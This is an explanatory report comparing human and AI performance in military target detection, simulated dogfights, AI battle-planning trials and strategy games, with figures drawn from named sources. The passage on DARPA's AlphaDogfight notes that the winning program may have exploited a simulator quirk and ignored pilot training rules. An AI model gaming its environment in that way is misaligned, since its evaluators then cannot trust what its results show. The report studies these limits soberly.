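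People miss some targets because they are rare, even when they have not been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, as airport screeners search bags for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

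In the example above, filtering raises the proportion of threats from one in a thousand objects to one in eleven alarms. The analyst has less to check, and people are better at spotting threats when they are more common. This benefit disappears if the software becomes so reliable that the person's only task is to wait for it to fail, because the person is then watching for rare mistakes, just as the people in Mackworth's experiment watched for rare double jumps.

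### Why software misses things

Software doesn't tire, but it learns to recognise threats from examples and can fail when a scene differs from them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military AI, describes a test in which engineers spent six days training a camera system to detect approaching people by having Marines walk in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the camera unnoticed, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one walked disguised as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like, but a human sentry would have found a moving cardboard box suspicious even without having seen one before.

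Opponents in a war have a strong reason to create such scenes. A Ukrainian drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". Camouflage fools people too, but every copy of a program has the same blind spot, so an enemy who finds a trick that fools one copy can expect it to work along the whole front until engineers retrain the software.

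### Four alarms

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. His reasons were that an American attack would begin with hundreds of missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

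The base rate supports Petrov's judgement. If such a system raises one false alarm a year and the yearly chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 100, only about one alarm in a hundred is real, however reliable the computer rates it. Petrov also used knowledge from outside the system about how a war would probably start. But engineers could have written part of his judgement as a rule to believe the satellites only if another sensor also detects an attack, and the Soviet Union later added a cross-check with a second type of satellite. Petrov also admitted he had been unsure, and another officer in his place might have passed the warning on.

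On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian code, but members of the crew had reported a fighter diving towards them. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft still on the ground.

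The investigation only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' view that the crew overrode a correct identification. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly but left people to work out what it was. Its large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen in the middle of a gun battle. A simple program that compared the readings for them might have prevented the mistake. Other people might also have avoided it, since the captain of the Sides, a nearby American frigate with less advanced equipment, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

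The Patriot batteries in the Iraq war of 2003 made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, a Patriot's software classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal did not get through, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. On 2 April, overlapping radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. Once the crew of a battery in automatic mode had made its launchers ready, the battery fired and killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. Between these two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft.

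The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that came within their reach. In the same weeks, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would make about four such errors in a war of that size. The board also found that the army had trained the crews to trust the software, and it recommended giving the crews more control. A person was in the loop when a Patriot shot down the Tornado, but that person lacked the information and the habit of doubt that Petrov had.

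In these cases, sometimes the person judged better and sometimes the machine did. People helped when they had evidence that the machine lacked, as Petrov did. The Vincennes crew had the same evidence as the machine but misread it, and the first Patriot crew only approved the machine's judgment. Such accidents can't show whether people or machines make more errors overall, because nobody investigates the thousands of aircraft that crews and computers identified correctly.

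### People and software on the same images

Comparisons are fairer when people and software search the same images. In 2017, Richard Marcum and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to find surface-to-air missile sites in satellite images of China and tested it on about 90,000 square kilometres in the south-east. Analysts took 60 hours to search the area by eye. When the network picked out likely sites for them to check, they took 42 minutes and were about as accurate, at roughly 90 per cent. This is an almost ideal task for software because missile sites have a distinctive layout and don't move.

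Drone video of a battlefield is harder. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, Project Maven sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from ScanEagle drones. Within about a week, the algorithm was recognising people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80 per cent accuracy.

The best-known comparison with people comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. Maven identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, so Maven was compared with trained specialists. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system a "C" in 2024.

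The tests differed, so these figures do not show that Maven got worse after 2017. The figures also combine every kind of object and give no false alarm rate, so a reader can't tell whether Maven was missing tanks or detecting tanks that weren't there. They include no score for the analysts in the same bad weather.

If 60 and 84 per cent are hit rates, and if the software and the analysts miss objects independently, both would miss only 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6 per cent. Checking everything that either reported would then find about 94 per cent of the objects, but it would also mean checking both sets of false alarms. A detector that is clearly worse than the analysts can therefore still help them if it fails on different pictures, though in snow or fog it may well fail on the same ones.

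Maven's advantage was speed. Bloomberg reported that an officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with the system and 30 without it. In Ukraine it also took in far more data, including satellite data and Russian soldiers' Instagram posts, than people could have sorted unaided, but The Kyiv Independent, summarising a New York Times report, describes the results there as mixed. More recent official statements about Maven cover how many targets it handles and how quickly, but do not show whether it has closed the gap with the analysts. Vision software has improved a great deal since 2024, so the gap may well be smaller now.

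### Lavender

Identifying members of an armed group is harder than identifying tanks, because membership isn't visible in a photograph. Israel used a system called Lavender for this task. Nearly everything public about it comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to a militant group, using signs such as contacts and changes of phone. They also said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

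According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found 90 per cent of them correct. If the other 10 per cent of the 37,000 names were wrong, the list marked 3,700 people by mistake. About 2.2 million people lived in Gaza, so the false alarm rate would be around 0.17 per cent, or one harmless person in 600. That rate is low for a detector, but it puts thousands of innocent people on a list for bombing. The officers said some people were marked because they had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone, and some police and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of militants.

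The true rate could be higher, because the check depended on the army's own view of who counted as a member. One source said the software's training data included civil defence workers. The article gives no hit rate, so readers can't tell how many militants the software missed.

The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could check the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. This check would not catch a man marked by mistake because he shared a militant's name.

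The Israeli army disputes the account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Even if the officers are right, the 90 per cent figure does not show whether Lavender was better or worse than people, because no one has published the error rate of the intelligence staff who earlier investigated targets one at a time.

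### Operation Epic Fury

The United States used these methods on a larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House statement quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). That is about 340 a day.

Officials have said publicly that Maven, software that Palantir now supplies, merged radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It proposed which unit should attack a target, with what weapons and from which direction. It could also read damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Anthropic's language model Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven.

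*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, the American headquarters for the region, used Claude within Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. "Generate" may overstate how many of these the software detected. Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, say the AI mainly helps with unknown or moving targets. Fixed targets, such as bases, come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. The software may therefore have spent the first day mostly sorting and ranking places that people had identified long before.

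A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A single reviewer would have had little time to check each one, but a hundred reviewers would have had more than two hours per target. Officials have not said how many people reviewed the targets, so the pace alone does not prove that the reviewers were careless.

There is no public error rate for the campaign. The White House said that every target was a legitimate military target, and news organisations have documented wrecked civilian buildings. Even if 99 per cent of the 13,000 identifications were correct, about 130 would have been wrong.

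### The school at Minab

On the first morning, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Just Security explains that the school stood on the same block as Revolutionary Guard navy buildings. A preliminary American assessment concluded that an American missile hit the school, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). By June, the United States had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

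A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). It concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself and had recklessly failed to establish what the building was (Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and no court has ruled on the case.

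The explanation of the error relies on unnamed officials, though several news organisations have reported much the same story. American records listed the whole site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose findings are more qualified than that headline. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, also describes a missed note and systems that did not exchange data.

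AI's role is disputed. Albergotti's sources blamed people alone and thought software would probably have caught the mistake, since even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Klare, however, describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

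According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Maven took the old military label from the records and recommended the site for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Erfan adds that some had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. By late October, the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry.

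These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People supplied a wrong label, the software passed it on, and other people apparently assumed that a person or a program had checked the label because the school was on the list. No published evidence suggests that Maven examined a recent picture of the school and mistook it for a barracks. A person noticed the change, but the organisation lost the report, much as the Gettysburg's strike group failed to act in time on what its lawyer had seen.

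The case is therefore a reason to trust a machine's target list less, but also to have machines do more of the checking. Software can quickly compare every target with recent images and public directories, which is tedious work for people. If such a check wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 13,000 sound targets, people would have 650 extra cases to examine over 38 days, or 17 a day. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Neither step helps if officers assume that the new check has found every error.

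### Flaws in software

Armed forces also have to find threats in computer code, and machines have become better at this very quickly. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. PHP's source code is public, so anyone could have read it before then.

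Finding flaws in code suits machines for the same reason dogfights do. A researcher can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it on a spare computer, so false alarms do little harm and a model can make thousands of attempts. Attackers can use the same models, and word of the PHP flaws leaked early. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, published by SC Media UK on 26 October, reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. The publication knew of no mass exploitation.

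Success at finding flaws does not carry over to noticing an intruder in a working network, which is much more like the problem of the 100,000 objects. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 1999 that intrusions are so rare among the millions of events a network records that an alarm system needs an extremely low false alarm rate to be useful.

### Where machines are ahead

The prediction that machines would overtake people first at detection was right for several tasks. Machines are better than any crew at tracking fast objects and predicting where they will land, which is why navies let the Phalanx fire by itself. They can also keep watch longer than any person. They search large areas for things with a known appearance far faster than trained analysts, and in Marcum's test they were no less accurate. AI models have also found serious flaws in code that experts had always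 been able to inspect.

In the Pentagon's figures from 2024, trained analysts were 24 points better than Maven at identifying objects. Maven might still do better than an exhausted sergeant, but the figures don't cover that case. There is no published comparison of people and machines on equal terms for deciding who belongs to an armed group, or whether a building is still a barracks. The evidence from Gaza and Minab consists largely of unnamed officials' accounts of one side's errors.

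*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) observes that automated air defences complete engagements without people only within a narrow range of conditions that people set in advance. The Patriot's failures in 2003 came when the sky was full of friendly aircraft, which was outside those conditions. A reviewer who has only 20 seconds can do little more than agree with the machine. For now, the best-supported arrangement is for machines to search everything and for people to check what they find, with enough time and information of their own.

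## Air combat and battle planning

The US military has tested machines against people in dogfights, which are close-range fights between aircraft, and in planning larger attacks. The dogfights give the clearer comparison because each one can have a winner.

### The AlphaDogfight trial

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in simulated dogfights, or fights between aircraft within sight of each other. Eight teams had each spent less than a year developing a program to fly an F-16. The program from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, beat the other seven and then beat an Air Force pilot 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000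 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's course for weapons instructors.

The rules appear in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, which describes the Lockheed Martin program that came second. That program also beat a graduate of the instructors' course 5–0. Each aircraft had only a gun, and the simulator did not track individual shells. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance *d* of between 500 and 3,000 feet:

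damage per second = (3,000 − *d*) ÷ 2,500.

If an undamaged aircraft had a health of 1, an attacker could destroy it in one second from 500 feet away, two seconds from 1,750 feet and ten seconds from 2,750 feet. An aircraft also lost if it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight with no winner after 300 seconds was a draw.

These rules reward flying straight at the opponent. Two jets approaching head-on, each at 500 miles an hour, close from 3,000 feet to 500 in 1.7 seconds. The damage rate averages 0.5 a second over that stretch, so in a single pass an attacker with perfect aim would do 85 per cent of the damage needed to win. An opponent with equally good aim would do the same, so the advantage goes to whichever aircraft keeps its nose on target more steadily.

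According to GTRI, a Georgia Tech research institute that also entered a program, Heron's program won largely by this method, which is difficult and which fighter pilots rarely use. Air Force training rules tell pilots not to pass within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict the angle of a gun attack. The program did not have to follow these rules, and a simulated collision could not kill anyone. Banger followed the rules at first and then tried to adapt, surviving longer in each fight but never hitting the program's aircraft.

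Five fights against one pilot are a small sample. A program that won only 55 per cent of such fights would still win five in a row about one time in twenty. Banger never landed a hit, which is stronger evidence that the program was much better.

But the two sides did not have the same information. The simulator gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed, orientation and remaining health, with no sensor error. Aviation Today (2020) quotes an Air Force weapons school graduate who called the program's aim "superhuman" but pointed out that no one has such perfect information in a real fight. Banger had to watch the opponent through a virtual-reality headset, which pilots do not normally train with. The program also reacted faster. The simulator accepted a command every 20 milliseconds, which is about ten times faster than a person reacts but far slower than the "nanosecond level"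 that Air Force Magazine describes.

### How a program learns to dogfight

Lockheed trained its program by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more. Its two main parts were neural networks. The actor set the throttle and the controls that turn the aircraft, based on the situation. The critic estimated how much reward each choice would eventually bring.

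Suppose the critic expects a hard left turn to earn 0.40 in total. The program makes the turn, immediately earns 0.02, and reaches a position from which the critic expects another 0.50. Future rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones, so if the discount is 1 per cent the better estimate is

0.02 + 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.515.

The critic raises its estimate for that turn in that situation, and the actor becomes more likely to choose it. Over many fights, the critic also raises its estimates for the earlier manoeuvres that led to a hit.

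A program that always chose the move it rated highest would never discover better ones. Lockheed's method therefore added a bonus for variety. The bonus is a constant multiplied by the entropy of the choice, which is 0 if the program always makes the same move and 0.69 if it picks evenly between two. Suppose the constant is 0.1, and the program estimates that turning left is worth 1.00 and turning right 0.98. Always turning left scores 1.00, while choosing evenly scores 0.99 + 0.07 = 1.06, so the program keeps trying both. If turning right were worth only 0.20, choosing evenly would score 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67, and the program would mostly turn left.

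Even so, an untrained program might never earn any reward, because the cone in front of the aircraft's nose covers about one part in 13,000 of the directions in which the opponent might be. Lockheed's engineers therefore used what fighter pilots know to decide which intermediate steps counted as progress, and rewarded the program for those steps as it learned manoeuvres by trial and error. They trained three networks in this way, each with its own rewards and suited to different situations, and then trained another network to switch between them during a fight.

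### From the simulator to the sky

Reinforcement learning produces a program suited to the environment it trained in. In real flight, sensors report the opponent's position late, imprecisely or not at all, and the aircraft does not respond exactly as the simulated one did. The Next Web (2020) suggested that the winner might have exploited a quirk of the simulator. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, warned that "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". Engineers cannot simply repeat the training in real aircraft, because untrained programs crash and a million five-minute fights would keep one jet in the air for nine and a half years.

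The Air Force therefore trains programs in simulation and tests them on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with people aboard who can take over. In 2023 the X-62A flew in the first dogfight between an AI and a human pilot in real aircraft (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing*, 2025). Officials declined to say who won. In May 2024 an AI flew the X-62A at more than 550 miles an hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). These flights show that a program can fly a dogfight safely enough for a senior official to ride along, but they don't show that it fights better than a pilot.

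In April 2026, an AI steered the X-62A towards a live target using data from an infrared sensor, which measures direction well but not distance (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The flights addressed the problem of perfect information, since the AlphaDogfight simulator had supplied both measurements exactly. The AI made 27 intercepts in eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*), and the target was a T-38 training jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). However, an intercept only brings the fighter into position, and Kohler does not mention whether the T-38 tried to escape. In parallel flights, engineers tested software that stops an AI from breaking limits set by its users. Such limits could include the training rules that Heron's program did not have to follow.

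DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit, so the technology is no longer limited to one special aircraft. A pilot stays in the cockpit to supervise and can switch between human and AI control. This progress roughly matches Javorsek's 2020 estimate that even a perfect program would need about ten years to reach a combat jet.

By September 2026 AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, and DARPA's next goal was combat beyond visual range. In Sweden, software from the German company Helsing had already flown a Saab Gripen E in mock fights of that kind in mid-2025. The physics that made dogfights easy to simulate is only a small part of simulating combat at long range, where a missile may fly for a minute or more, each side tries to jam the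 other's radar, and neither may know exactly where the other is. A simulator also needs good data on the enemy's radars and missiles, which the enemy keeps secret.

Machines outperformed expert pilots in simulated gunfights in 2020. The public evidence does not show whether they have done so in real aircraft.

### How software generates a course of action

A dogfighting program chooses its next control movement many times a second, while a battle planner has to combine aircraft, ships, tankers and satellites into a course of action that may take hours to carry out. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean paper, divides planning into analysing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them in war games or simulations, and choosing one. The US Air Force has divided the development stage further, into functions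 defined in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*.

Suppose a commander wants an enemy radar out of action within 90 minutes, and the target is under cloud. The software first needs the order as data: the target, the deadline, any areas to avoid and how much risk the commander will accept. Next it lists what could be done to the radar, such as destroying it or jamming it. For each effect it then looks for forces that could produce it, which the Air Force calls "effectors". Here are four ways of destroying the radar, with invented figures:

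| Force | Time needed | Works through cloud | Chance of success | Chance of losing an aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber with cruise missiles | 110 minutes | Yes | 90% | 1% |
| Fighters with infrared-guided bombs | 60 minutes | No | Very low | 10% |
| Fighters with satellite-guided bombs | 60 minutes | Yes | 90% | 10% |
| Warship with cruise missiles | 45 minutes | Yes | 70% | 0% |

The software rules out the bomber, which would arrive too late, and the infrared-guided bombs, which cannot detect the target. It then adds the support each remaining force needs. The fighters, for example, may need a tanker, a jamming aircraft and a safe route. If there are three suitable tankers, four jammers and five routes, this one option has 60 versions. Human planners would consider a few, but a computer can check them all for fuel, timing and conflicts with other missions.

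Finally, the software ranks the remaining options, for example by the chance of success minus *w* times the chance of losing an aircraft. If *w* is 1, the fighters score 0.80 and the warship 0.70. If *w* is 4, the fighters score 0.50 and the warship, still at 0.70, comes first. Someone has to choose *w* before the software can rank anything, and that choice is a judgement in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, like the officer's choice of *c* for the trucks.

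Software can do such a calculation quickly, but including every relevant constraint is harder. If the software has no rule about cloud, for example, the infrared-guided bombs stay on the list. The example also treats the radar as a passive target. Park and colleagues warn that a plan based on a wrong prediction of the enemy's actions may fail, even if the planners worked out the rest carefully.

### DASH 1 and DASH 2

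Van Joolen expected machines to recommend courses of action by 2020. In April 2025, the US Air Force began the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a public series of trials of such software. In each two-week trial in Las Vegas, software teams watch battle managers work, write a tool to help them and test it in a simulated battle. Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, so the recommended plans are mostly tactical and needed within minutes. The Air Force divides command into 52 decisions, and the early trials addressed one at a time.

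DASH 1 dealt with recognising what action a target calls for. American and Canadian crews took part, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. ExecutiveGov says they fought a battle with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force said the software made the crews seven times faster without adding mistakes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the crews always used the software second.

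In DASH 2, held in July 2025, six companies and a military team wrote software to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times as fast per course of action.

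Other official figures differ. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, said the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Claude produced ten options against three, only about three times as many. The figures may describe different tools or ways of counting, but the published accounts do not explain the difference, so although the software was clearly much faster, the exact amount is uncertain.

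Some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud cover. Staff make mistakes too, and the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

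So one flaw caused about two-thirds or more of that tool's errors. This helps engineers, because one repair removes many mistakes, but it is bad for a commander who receives the software before the repair. If each option had an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the top three would all fail less than 3 per cent of the time (0.3³). If they share a flaw, such as ignoring cloud, all three can fail together.

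Checking the options also takes time. An officer who needs two minutes to examine each of ten options will spend 20 minutes on them, longer than the staff took to write three. The software saves time only if its ranking is good enough for the officer to stop after the first few, or if its errors are easy to see, and Claude said the errors were subtle.

### DASH 3

The third trial, in September 2025, tested complete courses of action, including supporting forces. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven software teams. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled warship adrift at sea. The results, in Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, look decisive:

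| | Time | Viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best software tool | Under a minute | 97% |

The time in the table comes from Ohlund's description of the AI systems in general. He also called them "up to 90% faster", which would mean about two minutes.

This comparison sets the best tool's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for people overall. The published accounts do not give the other tools' scores or the best crew's. Luck can also raise the top score when the best tool is picked after the event. If all seven tools were really only as good as people, at 48 per cent, and judges scored 30 options from each, the best would typically score about 60 per cent by chance. Luck of that size cannot explain 97 per cent, so at least one tool probably did outperform these crews. The average tool may not have done so, and a strong crew may have come much closer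 to the best tool's score.

The crews were also working outside their normal training. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund says that most had experience of air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, satellites and cyber weapons. They had an hour to do so and were deliberately put under stress. One crew member was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews used unclassified imitations of their usual networks and data so that companies could take part without months of security checks.

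People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. People forgot or misremembered parts of it, unlike the best tools. But the company behind the winning tool had first cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The one-minute planning time does not include that human work, which someone would have to repeat whenever the forces or the orders changed.

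The trial still suggests that software would help a crew with unfamiliar weapons, too much to read and no time, which could easily happen in a real war. But it does not show that the software plans better than an experienced headquarters that has a specialist for each kind of weapon and works from its own data.

The published accounts also omit who the judges were, how many options they assessed, what standard they used for "viable", and whether they knew which options came from software. If the judges knew the source, their expectations could have affected the scores. If they checked mainly for errors in fuel, range and timing, the test favoured software, which reliably retrieves such figures from tables. The Air Force designed the trial, evaluated the options and released the results, so outsiders cannot check any of this.

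Even if the 97 per cent figure were reliable, it would show only that the plans could work, not how good they were. AlphaDogfight measured who won, whereas no one carried out these plans against an enemy free to respond. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the software's output "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point for people to improve.

DASH 3 was also a weak test for the error that Claude had described after DASH 2. The simulation did not fully include weather. Staff instead announced its effects, such as a closed airfield or a delay, so the results do not show whether the software would now notice cloud over a target. Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output from an AI model, but that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

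The result changes the case for having a person check the plans but does not remove it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to lower accuracy when they work with a machine that outperforms them, but here the machine produces more plans than anyone needs. Suppose it offers 100 plans, 97 of them viable, and an officer judges nine out of ten correctly. The officer will reject about ten good plans and nearly all the bad ones, leaving about 88, of which 99.7 per cent are viable. Losing ten good plans hardly matters when the commander needs only one. This benefit depends on the officer spotting the flaws, and people whose own plans were viable 48 per cent of the time may not spot them.

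### Joining the tools together

Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. In May 2026 a larger trial, called MASH, linked software for the three functions tested so far, so that one company's output became the next one's input. Space Force personnel joined the crews, and four allied countries observed. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and with the software they could finish five or six in that time. This is one participant's estimate, and the team had also gained a week's practice.

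*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported on MASH in July, when the Air Force was still analysing the data. Ohlund described faster decisions and more viable options but did not say what share of the options were viable. That share matters more in a chain of steps, because mistakes accumulate. If three steps are each right 97 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole chain is right 91 per cent of the time. With 13 steps, it is right 67 per cent of the time. People checking between steps could catch some of these errors, but this would slow the process.

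There is little public evidence from other countries to compare with these trials. Park and colleagues write that several states and companies are developing automated planners, but that secrecy keeps evaluations of complete systems scarce. Their paper proposes a design for such a planner.

The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, in which teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The host unit's veterans wrote the scenarios, and the rules of engagement could change in the middle of a battle. The article gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said the trial had focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what an opponent chooses, and had set crews problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real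 command than matching bombs to targets. They are also harder to score, because a judge can look up whether an aircraft has enough fuel but has to predict the enemy's reply to say whether a gamble was wise.

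## Strategy and crisis decisions

Programs have beaten the best human players at many strategy games, where the rules determine who wins. Real strategy has no agreed score, so experiments that put machines and people into the same crisis can show how their choices differ, but not whose choices were better.

### From Go to Diplomacy

In chess and Go, both players can see the whole board. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to search, so AlphaGo used neural networks to estimate which positions were promising. Each game that programs have mastered since then resembles war in another way.

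| Game | What it shares with war | Result against people |
|---|---|---|
| Go | Too many possibilities to calculate | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional, 4–1 in 2016 |
| Poker | Hidden cards and bluff | Programs beat leading professionals in 2017 and 2019 |
| StarCraft II | Real time and an unseen enemy | AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Diplomacy | Negotiation and broken promises | Cicero finished in the top 10% of an online league in 2022 |
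| Stratego | Forces of unknown strength | Ataraxos surpassed the best people in 2025 |
| Generals.io | Real time, an unseen enemy and long plans | A program beat the two strongest players in 2026 |

Hidden information calls for a different kind of skill. Suppose a Stratego player advances a piece whose rank the opponent can't see. The opponent gains 3 points by challenging a weak piece, loses 1 by challenging a strong one, and gains nothing by retreating. If the player never bluffs, the opponent should always retreat, which makes an occasional bluff safe. If a quarter of the advances are bluffs, the opponent's average gain from challenging is

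0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0,

so challenging is no better than retreating. A player who bluffs more often than this loses to an opponent who always challenges. A good program therefore has to be unpredictable in the right proportions.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) explains how Ataraxos does this. One neural network proposes moves and predicts who will win, and another guesses the ranks of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program searches ahead from those guesses before each move. It learned entirely by playing against itself, which cost a few thousand dollars.

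Generals.io is a simpler game than StarCraft, but its players also move in real time and see only part of the map. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, so they still won 26 and 36 per cent of their games against it.

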